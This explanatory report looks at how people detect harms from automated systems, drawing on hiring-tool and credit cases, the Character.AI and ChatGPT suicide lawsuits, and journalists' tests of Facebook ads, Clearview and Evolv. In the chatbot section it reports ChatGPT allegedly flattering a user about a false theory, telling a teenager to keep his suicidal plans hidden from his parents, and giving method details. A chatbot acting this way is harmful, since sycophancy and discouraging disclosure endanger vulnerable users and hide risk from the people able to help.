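Group B's pass rate is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70 of Group A's. US agencies have long used a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. To check whether luck could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between samples this large. Overall, 25.5 percent of applicants passed, so the calculation is

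z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/2000 + 1/2000)) ≈ 6.5

Anything above about 2 is unlikely to be luck, and 6.5 practically rules it out.

A rejected applicant from Group B has almost none of this information. Her chance of rejection was 79 percent, and it would have been 70 percent if the tool had treated her group like the other. Her rejection is therefore only 1.13 times as likely if the tool disadvantages her group, so it is almost no evidence that the tool does. Asking other applicants wouldn't help much. If she found 20 from each group, and 6 from Group A and 4 from Group B had passed, the ratio of pass rates would be 0.67, lower than the true ratio. But z would be only about 0.7, and chance often produces a gap that large.

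Even the full table doesn't settle the case, because the groups may differ in something relevant to the job. Suppose that some applicants hold a professional licence:

| Passed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With a licence | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Without a licence | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 240 of 1,600 (15%) |

Among the same 4,000 people, the tool passes equally qualified applicants at equal rates, and the entire gap arises because fewer people in Group B have the licence. The question is then whether the job requires one. Under US employment law on race and sex, the employer has to show that it does, and even then the plaintiffs can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less harm to their group. Employers have an easier defence in age cases, where they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.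 In the SafeRent case, credit history was the equivalent of the licence, and the plaintiffs argued that it matters much less when a voucher pays most of the rent.

### Mobley v. Workday: from suspicion to data

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications, including features that compare applicants with a job posting. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he sent more than 100 applications to employers that used Workday's AI features and was rejected every time. He filed a complaint with the EEOC in 2021 and sued Workday in February 2023.

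The speed of some rejections was one of the things that made the applicants suspicious. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes a later filing in which Mobley and four other applicants over 40 said they had together submitted more than 3,000 applications, and that some rejections arrived within minutes or in the middle of the night. A rejection at 3 a.m. suggests that a computer sent it, but employers can schedule emails, so the timing doesn't show that a computer made the decision, much less that age or race played a part.

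The number of rejections is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) cites the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that average chance independently of the others, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time by bad luck. But the chances are not independent, because the same CV goes to every employer. A long run of rejections may reflect something in the CV, an unrealistic choice of jobs or a biased tool, and Mobley cannot tell which from the emails he receives.

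Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare only the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants, and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. This would be a good answer to a charge of intentional discrimination, which Judge Rita Lin has rejected in this case, but not to a disparate impact claim, for which a neutral-looking criterion can be enough. According to another Fisher Phillips article, Mobley argues that his historically Black college could reveal his race and his graduation year his age.

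To reach discovery, Mobley had to allege facts that made his claim plausible, but he did not yet need statistics. He then asked Workday for the group membership data behind its bias evaluations, its internal data and audit documents, and records of who had applied to several companies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), an order of 19 May 2025. Workday replied that the group membership data did not exist, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted that. She asked for further arguments on the audits and the applicant records.

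A year later Beeler decided against the plaintiffs on both. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) summarises her order of 29 May 2026. Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were done for legal advice. It also did not have to produce its customers' applicant records, since it had no legal right to obtain them on demand. Yet some of those customers, when subpoenaed, had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work together on a solution. She did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for federal agencies, because it uses the same tools for its own hiring and the reports might show what it knew about disparities.

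Workday may already have tested for the disparity that the plaintiffs are trying to prove, but under the ruling on bias tests they may never learn the results. If the tests did find a disparity, someone inside the company detected it first. The same protection could keep test results from plaintiffs in other cases. Maatman and his co-authors, who write for a law firm's blog aimed at employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests to preserve it. Laws that require bias audits of hiring tools avoid this problem by making some results public.

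The case has since grown. On 16 May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective of applicants aged 40 and over, allowing others to be notified of the age claim and join it. Workday had speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied in her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that "allegedly widespread discrimination" was no reason to deny them notice. In 2026 she also allowed disparate impact claims by job applicants under the federal age law to proceed, and on 6 July she refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She has also criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers, saying in January that evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel".

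On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for alleged race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the three features at issue came from two different companies, that each employer decides whether to switch them on, and that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence the features ever scored them. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from court discovery contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

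If Workday is right about the data, the plaintiffs have pursued an age discrimination case for more than three years and still can't fill in a table like the one above for age. They could have better evidence on race or sex, and Workday's filings give only its side. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet shown whether Workday's tools discriminate.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same experience, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This suggests that an applicant can't tell from the outcome whether the software was involved. It doesn't clear the software, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected everywhere, so their accounts can't reveal a difference in rejection rates.

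Yu and Hutson note that algorithmic discrimination often does a little harm to each of many people in different circumstances, which makes it harder to persuade a court to treat them as a class. Plaintiffs need the group to show the pattern, but the defendant can argue that its members' circumstances differ too much for them to sue together.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's. He wrote that they filed joint tax returns and that her credit score was better than his. Customer service staff could not explain the difference to her. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap in his household. New York's Department of Financial Services announced an investigation within days, when the card had been on the market for about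 three months.

The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and reported in March 2021 that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had not unlawfully discriminated against women. Men and women with similar credit records had generally received similar results. Lenders look at each person's own record, which may contain less history if that person has mostly used a card on a spouse's account. Many of the couples who complained had assumed that shared finances would lead to the same credit limit. The department also criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

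Hansson was right that the limits differed enormously. He also had a better comparison than most customers have, with someone who shared his income and home. He still mistook the cause, because the two of them differed in a way neither could see. He was like someone in the invented hiring example who notices that fewer people in Group B passed but doesn't know about the licence. The department did not have to decide whether lenders should rely on credit histories that marriage can distort, though that is a fair question.

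One false alarm shows why a complaint's reliability depends on what the person claims to know, though it doesn't give an error rate for complaints of this kind. Williams could hardly be mistaken about whether he was the man in the picture, and Holmen knew that he had not killed his children. But Hansson and Mobley each drew a conclusion about how a system treats thousands of strangers. The Apple Card complaints were still useful because they led to a check by an authority that could get the data. The check took 16 months, much less time than the Mobley lawsuit has already taken.

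### How long the cases took

For the private lawsuits, the last column gives the decision or settlement.

| Case | Deployment | First notice | First publication or complaint | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup | Unknown | Early 2020 | 2020 (EEOC charge) | May 2022 (EEOC lawsuit) |
| Moffatt | Unknown | By February 2023 | 2023 (tribunal claim) | February 2024 (decision) |
| Williams | 2017 | January 2020 | June 2020 | June 2024 (settlement) |
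| Holmen | November 2022 | August 2024 | March 2025 | None known |
| SafeRent | Unknown | 2021 | May 2022 | November 2024 (settlement) |
| Mobley | Unknown | By 2021 | 2021 (EEOC charge) | No ruling on discrimination |
| Apple Card | August 2019 | November 2019 | November 2019 | March 2021 (no violation found) |

The dates of first notice are when the people in these cases noticed the errors, so any detection lags are upper limits. Pincus confirmed her suspicion in about a day, and the EEOC sued about two years later. Williams's case settled more than four years after the interview in which he saw the picture. Most of his detection lag passed before he had anything to look at, because the software produced the match in March 2019, ten months before the police arrested him.

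### Why most people never notice

Many people don't know that software assessed them. Rite Aid allegedly told its staff to keep the technology secret. Even without such secrecy, an applicant on an employer's Workday page can't see which features the employer has switched on. To belong to the age collective, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features, and Bot Mutiny reports that Workday now objects to the lack of evidence on this point. Applicants couldn't have collected that evidence, because any records of who was scored would be with Workday or the employers.

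People who are given no reasons for a decision have nothing to check. Louis learned that a low score was the problem, so she knew whom to sue. An applicant who is told only that the employer chose other candidates cannot find out whether the tool misread a date on the CV or overlooked a qualification, even though the applicant could quickly correct such mistakes.

People also rarely have another case to compare with their own. Pincus created one by applying twice, but a person can't easily request a second mortgage decision or a second police search under another identity, and false details on a form can cause legal trouble. Spouses sometimes compare credit limits, but job applicants rarely meet the people who got the interview, and they would need hundreds of them for a useful comparison.

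People rarely uncover errors made in their own favour. If a faulty tool ranks an applicant too highly, that applicant gets an interview and has no reason to ask why, while the better candidate who lost the place doesn't know about the error.

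## Families, chat logs and the lawsuits over consumer chatbots

Arve Hjalmar Holmen knew at once that ChatGPT's story about him was false. But a teenager who tells a chatbot that life feels meaningless, and gets a warm reply agreeing with him, has no fact to check the reply against and may think the conversation is going well. In the two best-known lawsuits over consumer chatbots, the user never complained, but his parents did after he had died and they had learned what was on his devices.

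### Why the harm stays out of sight

A parent can see that a child is typing, but not what the chatbot replies. Normally the only full copies of the conversation are in the user's account and on the company's servers.

Users may also like the replies that harm them, and few people report a product for flattering them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the chatbot too flattering. That year Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent weeks on what ChatGPT told him was a revolutionary mathematical theory. Whenever he asked whether the theory was real, ChatGPT assured him that it was, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him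 in 91 percent. Brooks has said that he began to realize the theory wasn't real when he described it to Google's chatbot, Gemini. Gemini's answer gave him something to compare with ChatGPT's, as Wendy Pincus's second job application did for her.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, used Character.AI, an app launched in 2022 for chatting with invented characters. During 2023 he quit the basketball team, his grades dropped and he kept to his room, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. His parents found him a tutor and a therapist. In February 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, took away his phone after trouble at school, and he seemed to return to normal. But according to the lawsuit, as WKMG (2024) reported it, he was desperate to talk to "Dany", a character he said he had fallen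 in love with. Later that month he found the phone, and he died by suicide moments after a last exchange with the character.

Taking her son's phone away would have seemed like a success to Garcia. She learned about the chatbot only after his death, when the police searched the phone. He had used the app for about ten months. CafeMom's *Mom Sues AI Company Claiming Her Son's Virtual Relationship Led to Suicide* quotes an interview in which she said the police told her that Character.AI was "the first thing that popped up". The police had the evidence first, but Garcia is the first person known to have treated it as evidence of a product fault.

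Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in October 2024, with screenshots of the chats as evidence. Tech Justice Law, which represents her, says the characters sent Setzer romantic messages and repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide after he mentioned it. A screenshot may not show what a chatbot originally wrote, because Character.AI lets users edit its replies. But the app labels edited replies, and lawyers for two other families in a second suit against the company said that nobody had edited the logs they cited, Michigan Public (2024) reported. The company also has its own copy of the chats, which it could use to show that a screenshot had been altered.

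The judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025 and rejected, at that stage, the argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms, and no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, four months after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to Futurism's *Don't Look Away*, he left no note, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched for clues to why he had done it. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, says that OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever" if his parents had not searched his devices.

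Adam's parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that he wrote about suicide from late 2024, and that by January 2025 ChatGPT was answering his questions about methods, sometimes adding crisis resources before continuing. When he considered telling his mother how he felt, ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the sign hidden. If the quotations are fair, the replies discouraged Adam from doing what could have led a parent to discover the conversations.

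The parents sued on 26 August 2025. OpenAI said in a post the same day that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It wrote that it had "learned over time" that this could happen, so it had noticed the general weakness before the lawsuit, though the post gives no date. The parents were the first people known to have discovered what ChatGPT had written to their son, but OpenAI is the first known detector of the general weakness.

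OpenAI may have missed the weakness before launch because of how it tested the model. The plaintiffs infer from the documentation for GPT-5, a later model, that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with one harmful question at a time. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions in those tests and 73.5 percent when OpenAI later used conversations of several turns. The later tests were also harder in other ways, so length may not account for the whole drop. Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, far more than the several turns in the later tests.

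In October 2025 the lawyers added evidence from OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT, which they could get without court discovery. The 2022 version told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm. A May 2024 version told it to let users who raised suicide "feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of prohibited content and asked for extra care instead. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the lawyers' summary, says these documents changed their theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. There is a reasonable argument for moving away from refusals, since an abrupt refusal can leave a suicidal person alone, and the May 2024 rules still told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. The lawyers argue in the complaint that this instruction was impossible to reconcile with the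 one to stay in the conversation.

In November 2025, OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the chats shows it did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Both sides are relying on the same log, and their descriptions are compatible because a reply can recommend a helpline and then continue the discussion. The log is good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but it can't show whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT. No verdict or settlement in the case is publicly known.

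### Between the flag and a person

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for risk and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. They say that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, but that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. The complaint's account of the flags doesn't identify any employee who saw one, so the flags are like unread error logs, which the rule for naming a first detector excludes.

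Even the claim that the software flagged the messages at the time needs proof. The complaint says the systems tracked Adam "in real-time", but it doesn't explain how the lawyers got the scores. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run the saved messages through it after his death. In that case, the scores would show only that the software could flag such messages, and OpenAI's internal records would be the only way to confirm whether it flagged them at the time.

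The software also missed the final photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scoring it 0 percent for self-harm although the preceding months of conversation made its meaning plain. Setzer's last messages, in which he told the character that he would "come home", pose the same problem. Around the time of Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI announced a pop-up with a suicide helpline, triggered by "certain phrases related to self-harm or suicide", according to NewsNation's *Woman says teen son died by suicide amid relationship with AI chatbot*. Those phrases are unlikely to include "come home". The Raine complaint says that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations and that doing so "would have revealed" the danger, which implies that OpenAI did not analyse them that way.

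The company decides what happens after a chat is flagged. The software can show a helpline number, end the chat or pass it to an employee. OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that a small team reviewed the chats of users who appeared to be planning to harm others. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people*. Human review doesn't guarantee action. OpenAI staff reviewed the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker and did not alert the police.

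The volume of ChatGPT messages makes human review hard. The complaint cites OpenAI's figure of up to 99.8 percent accuracy for its self-harm detection software. In mid-2025, users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. If the software wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of them, it would raise five million false alarms daily, far too many for people to read.

Reviewing people instead of messages looks more manageable. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes on each person's chats would take 100,000 hours a week, the work of about 2,500 full-time staff, before counting false alarms. That would be expensive, but large online platforms have employed more moderators than that. A high threshold would reduce the work and might still have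 been enough in Adam's case, since 23 of his messages scored above 90 percent, slightly more than one a week from December to his death.

More review means more strangers read private chats. Two ChatGPT users have proposed a class action against OpenAI, saying it misled them about outside companies reviewing millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent in some situations. These alerts go to someone who knows the child, but only if the family has linked the parent's and child's accounts. Florida objects in its complaint that OpenAI doesn't require this.

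### From private suits to public action

Once the Raine case was public, other families and users could recognise their own experience in it. Two groups of lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025, and dozens were pending a year later. Public authorities had also started to act, mostly on evidence that others had found.

In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned chatbot makers about harm to children, citing reported cases and Meta's leaked chatbot guidelines. On 11 September, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that children use. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study markets and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, but it can use their answers in investigations. Claims Journal notes that such studies can take years. Axios linked the inquiry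 to press stories about teenagers' suicides and to the parents' lawsuits. The FTC also demanded company documents, which the families had mostly lacked.

On 1 June 2026, almost 14 months after the Raines searched their son's devices, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It had opened a criminal investigation that spring, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The state got those logs through a murder case, so the authority, unusually, had some of the primary evidence itself.

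Florida's civil complaint is largely second-hand. The state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. For harm to users, the complaint cites the Raines' lawsuit and two others, newspapers and magazines, and outside researchers who posed as teenagers, but no test by the state. Copying from these sources introduced an error. Florida's complaint says that ChatGPT went "so far as to write his suicide note for him", but the Raines' complaint, which it cites, says only that ChatGPT offered to help write one.

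On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a group of states. A source told Reuters that the subpoena asks for documents on subjects including user engagement, health data, minors and internal policies (*OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, 2026). It is not known what prompted the investigation. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general about it and got no answers (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".

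On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share the same counsel and long identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They draw on whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. They also argue that some safeguards are easy to get around, but it isn't clear whether any state tried to do so itself.

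| Public action | Families and victims | Press and outside researchers | The authority's own tests | Company documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC orders, September 2025 | Lawsuits in the background | Stories in the background | None known | Demanded |
| Florida suit, June 2026 | Three lawsuits cited | Cited throughout | None known | Public statements and advertising |
| Multistate subpoena, June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Demanded |
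| Eight state suits, October 2026 | Harm to users alleged; source unclear | Unclear | None known | Public claims and admissions; insiders' accounts |

OpenAI responded to the eight suits by citing its protections for younger users and saying that "no system can be perfect". The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some also want limits on self-improving models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Texas has reportedly also sued, but Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026) relays this from a newsletter and gives no details of the claims.

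The states' consumer protection claims avoid the hardest question in the Raine case, which is whether ChatGPT caused a death. Florida can prove that OpenAI misled people about safety without settling that question, and a chat log can help by contradicting an advertisement. OpenAI can reply that a few terrible conversations aren't representative of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The states would then need to know how often such conversations occur, and only OpenAI has the records to count them.

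Private lawyers have a financial reason to look for that evidence. Before the October suits, Iowa's attorney general asked to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for a contingent fee to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it, according to the office's *Retention of Special Counsel*. The fee resembles the rewards for employees who expose health care fraud, but these lawyers start outside the company, so they will need court discovery to learn whether anyone at OpenAI saw flags like the ones on Adam's messages.

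## Journalists: leaks, records and tests

The Raines could read what ChatGPT had written because it was on their son's devices. Reporters usually start without such records, and a company under suspicion has little reason to help them. Reporters can still use the product themselves, obtain documents, or read what the company promises its customers.

### ProPublica buys an ad

In 2016, Facebook let advertisers choose their audience from a menu of categories. Some were "Ethnic Affinities", which Facebook assigned to users based on the pages and posts they had liked. Advertisers could exclude users in these categories, and the excluded users could not notice because Facebook showed them a different ad. But anyone placing an ad could see the option to exclude groups, and almost anyone could place an ad.

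Reporters at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica bought an ad aimed at people looking for a home and excluded users with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it in 15 minutes. *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, published in late October 2016, quoted a civil rights lawyer who called the options "massively illegal". Facebook said it had introduced the affinity categories within the past two years, so the detection lag was at most about two years.

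ProPublica clarified on 28 October that the test ad was in Facebook's housing categories but did not itself offer housing. This weakened the test, because the Fair Housing Act covers ads for selling or renting a home. Two weeks later, Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using ethnicity to filter who saw ads for housing, jobs or credit, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). In February 2017 it announced an automated system to catch such ads.

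The reporters tested that promise in November 2017 by buying dozens of ads for rental housing, including one for a fictional flat with the same audience settings as the year before. Others excluded mothers of high school children, Jews, Spanish speakers or people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad, all but one of them within three minutes, and blamed a "technical failure", ProPublica reported. The reporters deleted each ad as soon as Facebook approved it, so their tests proved that a landlord could discriminate this way, but not how many landlords had.

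The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) began examining Facebook after the first article but closed the inquiry before the second. In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and other housing groups sued Facebook. HUD filed its own complaint on 13 August 2018 and charged Facebook with housing discrimination on 28 March 2019. Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court. On 21 June 2022, the Justice Department sued the company, by then called Meta, and settled the case the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*. It also agreed to change how it delivers housing ads, which ProPublica's tests had not examined.

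### Skew that no advertiser chose

HUD (2019) alleged that Facebook's own software used protected characteristics to decide who saw a housing ad, even when the advertiser wanted a broad audience. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" of this. A spokesperson told ProPublica that Facebook had declined to give HUD data on who was seeing the ads, citing privacy.

Facebook uses an auction to choose which ad to show a user. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, adds a score for the ad's quality, and shows the ad with the highest total. Suppose a timber company bids $1 per click for a job ad, and the software predicts that 3 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth 3 cents when the user is a man and 1 cent when the user is a woman. If a rival ad is worth 2 cents for both, Facebook shows the job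 ad to men and the rival ad to women, even though the timber company didn't exclude anyone.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on their own ads to test whether this happens. The ads used identical targeting, but the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for timber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for taxi jobs.

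Users' clicks could have caused the difference, so the researchers also ran ads with images more than 98 percent transparent. People saw a blank white square, but a computer could still read the picture. Delivery still differed significantly depending on the hidden image, which suggests that Facebook's automated estimate of relevance played a role. Budget also affected who saw the same ad. The audience was over 55 percent male on a very low budget and under 45 percent male on a high one. The findings covered only the researchers' own ads, because Facebook had the data on everyone else's.

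Their paper appeared in April 2019, after HUD's charge, so HUD can't have based its allegation on the published version. A lawyer in a related age discrimination case said his side had been making the same argument for nearly a year. The researchers supplied the public measurements that Facebook said HUD lacked.

Under the settlement, Meta built a system to make the audience that sees a housing ad more closely match the audience eligible to see it. The mismatch, called variance, is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the two audiences. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but the audience that sees the ad is 40 percent men and 60 percent women, the variance is (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. Of the housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7 percent had to stay below 0.1 for gender and 81 percent for estimated race.

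Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same ads with and without the system. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The official reviewer, whom Meta pays, could not have found the cost increase because it receives no cost data and runs no test ads. It mainly recalculates the results from figures that Meta supplies. Nine years after ProPublica first did so, buying ads and observing the results was still a more independent check than the official review. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

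### How a confidential memo reached The New York Times

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photos from websites and sold police an app that could identify a stranger from a single photo. The people in the photos didn't know about it, and the police who used it had no reason to complain. Emails from Clifton, New Jersey, show that officers liked the app partly because they could run searches on people in the field without telling them.

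US public records laws let anyone request documents from a police department. MuckRock, a nonprofit news site that files such requests, worked with the transparency group Open the Government to ask the country's largest departments how they acquired and used facial recognition. Atlanta was the first to release records on the facial recognition app Clearview, including one from August 2019 that put the number of agencies using it at about 200. MuckRock reported that Freddy Martinez of Open the Government then asked other departments about Clearview by name.

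According to the New Statesman, Martinez found a legal memo marked "Privileged & Confidential" and passed it to Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* in November 2019. In the memo, Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general and a lawyer for Clearview, assured police that they could use the app without violating the Constitution or state biometric and privacy laws. Marketplace's *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI could change privacy as we know it* (2023), which includes an excerpt from Hill's book, describes the company trying to keep its existence secret while selling to police around the country. Selling to police made secrecy harder because they have to answer records requests.

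Hill's article appeared on 18 January 2020. Clearview said that its customers by then included more than 600 law enforcement agencies and some private security companies. The fraud researchers Dyck, Morse and Zingales credit a newspaper only with what its own reporters uncover, and by that standard Martinez comes before Hill. He is the first person known to have had the evidence and treated it as a problem, by November 2019 at the latest.

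### Fines that Clearview has not paid

The connection to the press is unusually clear in Italy's case against Clearview. The Garante opened the case on its own initiative "following press reports", according to *Facial recognition* (2022), a summary republished by the EDPB, the body that brings together Europe's data protection authorities. The Garante received four complaints and alerts from two organisations during 2021, and fined Clearview €20 million in February 2022. *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI for illegally monitoring and processing biometric data*, from the campaign group EDRi, attributes the fine to a May 2021 complaint by the Hermes Centre, along with individual complaints and the investigations that followed the 2020 revelations. The two accounts are compatible, since a complaint can strengthen a case that is already open.

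The Hermes complaint was one of several that privacy groups filed together in five countries. The Dutch authority opened its investigation on 6 March 2023 after complaints from people in Clearview's database, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). Those people had to hear of Clearview before they could find out they were in its database, so the original reporting may have helped cause these complaints too, even though the authority names only the complainants.

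| Country | Fine | Date | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | February 2022 | No payment reported |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | May 2022 | Tribunal overturned it in 2023; higher tribunal reversed that in 2025; under appeal |
| Greece | €20 million | July 2022 | No payment reported |
| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | October 2022 and 2023 | No payment reported |
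| Netherlands | €30.5 million | September 2024 | No payment reported |

The four EU countries' fines come to €95.7 million. Clearview had paid none of it by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian newsrooms. The company appears to have no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect such fines. Greece tried to deliver its decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to collect it. A Greek official told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment." Clearview says EU law doesn't apply to it because it has no premises or customers there.

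The British case raises a similar question. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, who enforces UK privacy law, had no power to fine Clearview. In October 2025 a higher tribunal accepted three of the Commissioner's four grounds of appeal and sent the case back for a decision on the fine, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). One issue is whether UK law covers work a private company does for foreign police.

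A private lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union brought under Illinois's biometric privacy law had more practical effect. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving private businesses and individuals access to its database, with limited exceptions, but police across the country continued to use it.

### Reading the sales pitch

In December 2023, the technology news site 404 Media reported that Cox Media Group, an American broadcaster with an advertising business, was selling a service called "active listening". Cox claimed in its marketing that the service could pick up conversations near phones and other smart devices and use them to target ads. The company had published these claims on its website, so 404 Media did not need a source inside Cox. Cox responded that it did not listen to conversations and used anonymised data from other companies. In August 2024, 404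 Media published a pitch deck in which Cox had made similar claims to potential customers.

In August 2026, about 32 months after the first article, the FTC finalized orders totalling $930,000 for false advertising. It alleged that the service did not do what the marketing claimed, and that Cox had therefore misled the businesses that bought it. If the claims had been true, Cox would have been eavesdropping. The story must have looked like confirmation to the many people who already suspected that their phones listened to them.

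Reporters can check a company's marketing against test results. Evolv Technology sells scanners to schools and stadiums and said they used AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment, used public records requests to get documents about a test of the scanners. The BBC reported in November 2022 that the full results, which had not been in the public version, showed that the scanner missed large knives in 42 percent of 24 walk-throughs. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 61 percent, but even 24 percent would be alarming for a weapons scanner at a school.

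The FTC sued Evolv and settled with it in November 2024. It alleged that the company had made deceptive claims about its scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless items. Evolv paid no fine but had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC's complaint described an October 2022 stabbing with a seven-inch knife that a student had carried past a school's scanners. The school's staff learned of the missed knife from the stabbing, not from a reporter. IPVM had the test results, which suggested that the miss might not be an isolated one.

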